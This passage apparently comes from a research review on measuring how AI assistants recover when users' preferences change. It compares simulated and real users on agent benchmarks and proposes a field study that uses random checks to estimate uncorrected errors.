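Most benchmarks in the earlier sections avoid these problems by using simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this substitution with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose successor AgentChangeBench extends. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, then had 31 language models play the same role in the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

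Several differences probably made the simulators easier to serve than people. The simulators tended to be more polite and to give more details at once. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. When something went wrong, people were more likely to blame the agent, whereas many simulators tried another approach. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These counts come from matching phrases, however, and include messages that did not follow an error.

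Simulated users may make agents appear to recover faster than they would with people. A simulated user like Avery in PAHF explains the new preference, while a person might say only "not this again." *UserProxyBench* (2026) adds that a simulator can leak information or end a conversation early without affecting the agent's final score. A leak would shorten the measured recovery time, and an early ending could cut off the recovery.

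Tests with simulated users can understate or overstate how well an agent does with real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real customers on 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Part of this gap could be chance, because each difficulty level had only three tasks and the researchers set the levels from five simulated runs.

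The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. On the full set of retail tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, about as much as a better agent might. The simulations also matched some people better than others. Seshadri and colleagues found that the average gap between simulated and real results was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second.

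In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. An agent could therefore return to its old benchmark score after a goal change without satisfying the user.

Neither study was designed to test goal changes, and the participants followed instructions instead of pursuing their own goals. The size of the bias in recovery time is therefore unknown. To estimate it, researchers could have people play the users in a small part of an existing recovery benchmark. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend this kind of check, with easy and hard tasks from every subject area, to see whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

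### A feasible field study

A field study could recruit people who already use an assistant for recurring tasks, such as ordering food or planning travel, and ask for their consent to link its logs to their survey answers. Logs alone would not be enough because they don't record when users' preferences changed. Anthropic let outside groups run privacy-preserving analyses of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, but even that kind of access would not provide those dates.

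The study could work as follows:

1. At the start, each participant lists about 20 preferences that affect what the assistant should do.
2. Once a week, the participant reports which of these have changed, the earliest and latest dates on which each change could have happened, and whether it is lasting or temporary. The assistant never sees these answers.
3. The researchers randomly assign each participant to one of two versions of the assistant, which differ only in how they update their memory.
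4. After a random 10% of tasks, the participant says whether the result was what they wanted and, if not, what would have been.

Companies already run experiments like the third step. *Wink* (2026) reports a randomized comparison on a coding assistant used by thousands of developers. Engineers had to intervene fewer times with a system that detects and corrects the agent's mistakes. In a study of recovery, each person should keep the same version throughout, because notes written by one version would affect the other. Tang, Cao and colleagues also suggest randomizing individual decisions, which would suit a smaller question, such as whether the assistant should check an old preference before acting on it.

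The random checks let researchers estimate how many errors users leave uncorrected. Suppose a participant gives the assistant 200 tasks, corrects 20 of them without being asked, and finds 5 errors in 20 random checks. Each checked task stands for ten, so the estimated total is 50 errors, and the participant left about 30 of them uncorrected. An estimate from 20 checks is very rough for one person, but the researchers can pool the checks across the panel. They can also check more often in the weeks after a reported change, provided they record the probability of each check and weight each error by one divided by that probability.

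The checks should cover tasks where the assistant did nothing, or they would repeat the problem of selective feedback. For example, researchers might ask a participant "Should the assistant have ordered lunch today?" on randomly chosen days when it didn't.

Researchers can measure retention by checking preferences that did not change. For example, if a participant becomes vegetarian but still wants lunch at noon and no nuts, they can check whether the agent still gets the lunchtime and nuts right. Participants who report no changes in a given month can also serve as an approximate control group. If the agent's error rate rises for them in the same week as for everyone else, a software update is a more likely cause than a change in preferences.

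The number of changes would probably limit the study more than the number of tasks. In HorizonBench's survey of 160 people, about 82 events met the three-point standard in 13 weeks, or roughly one for every two people. At that rate, collecting 400 changes in 13 weeks would require nearly 800 people. If one version of the assistant recovers within ten tasks from 60% of changes and the other from 73%, a study with 200 independent changes for each version would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting unplanned events would increase the number of changes, but many would involve preferences that the assistant never has to act on.

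The researchers could then plot cumulative recovery for each version twice, starting from the earliest plausible date of each change and then from the latest. To test whether the weekly questions speed up recovery, they could survey a random subset of the panel only once a month. Those participants would date their changes less precisely, but their random checks would still show whether the assistant made more errors when users had no weekly reminders of what they had changed.
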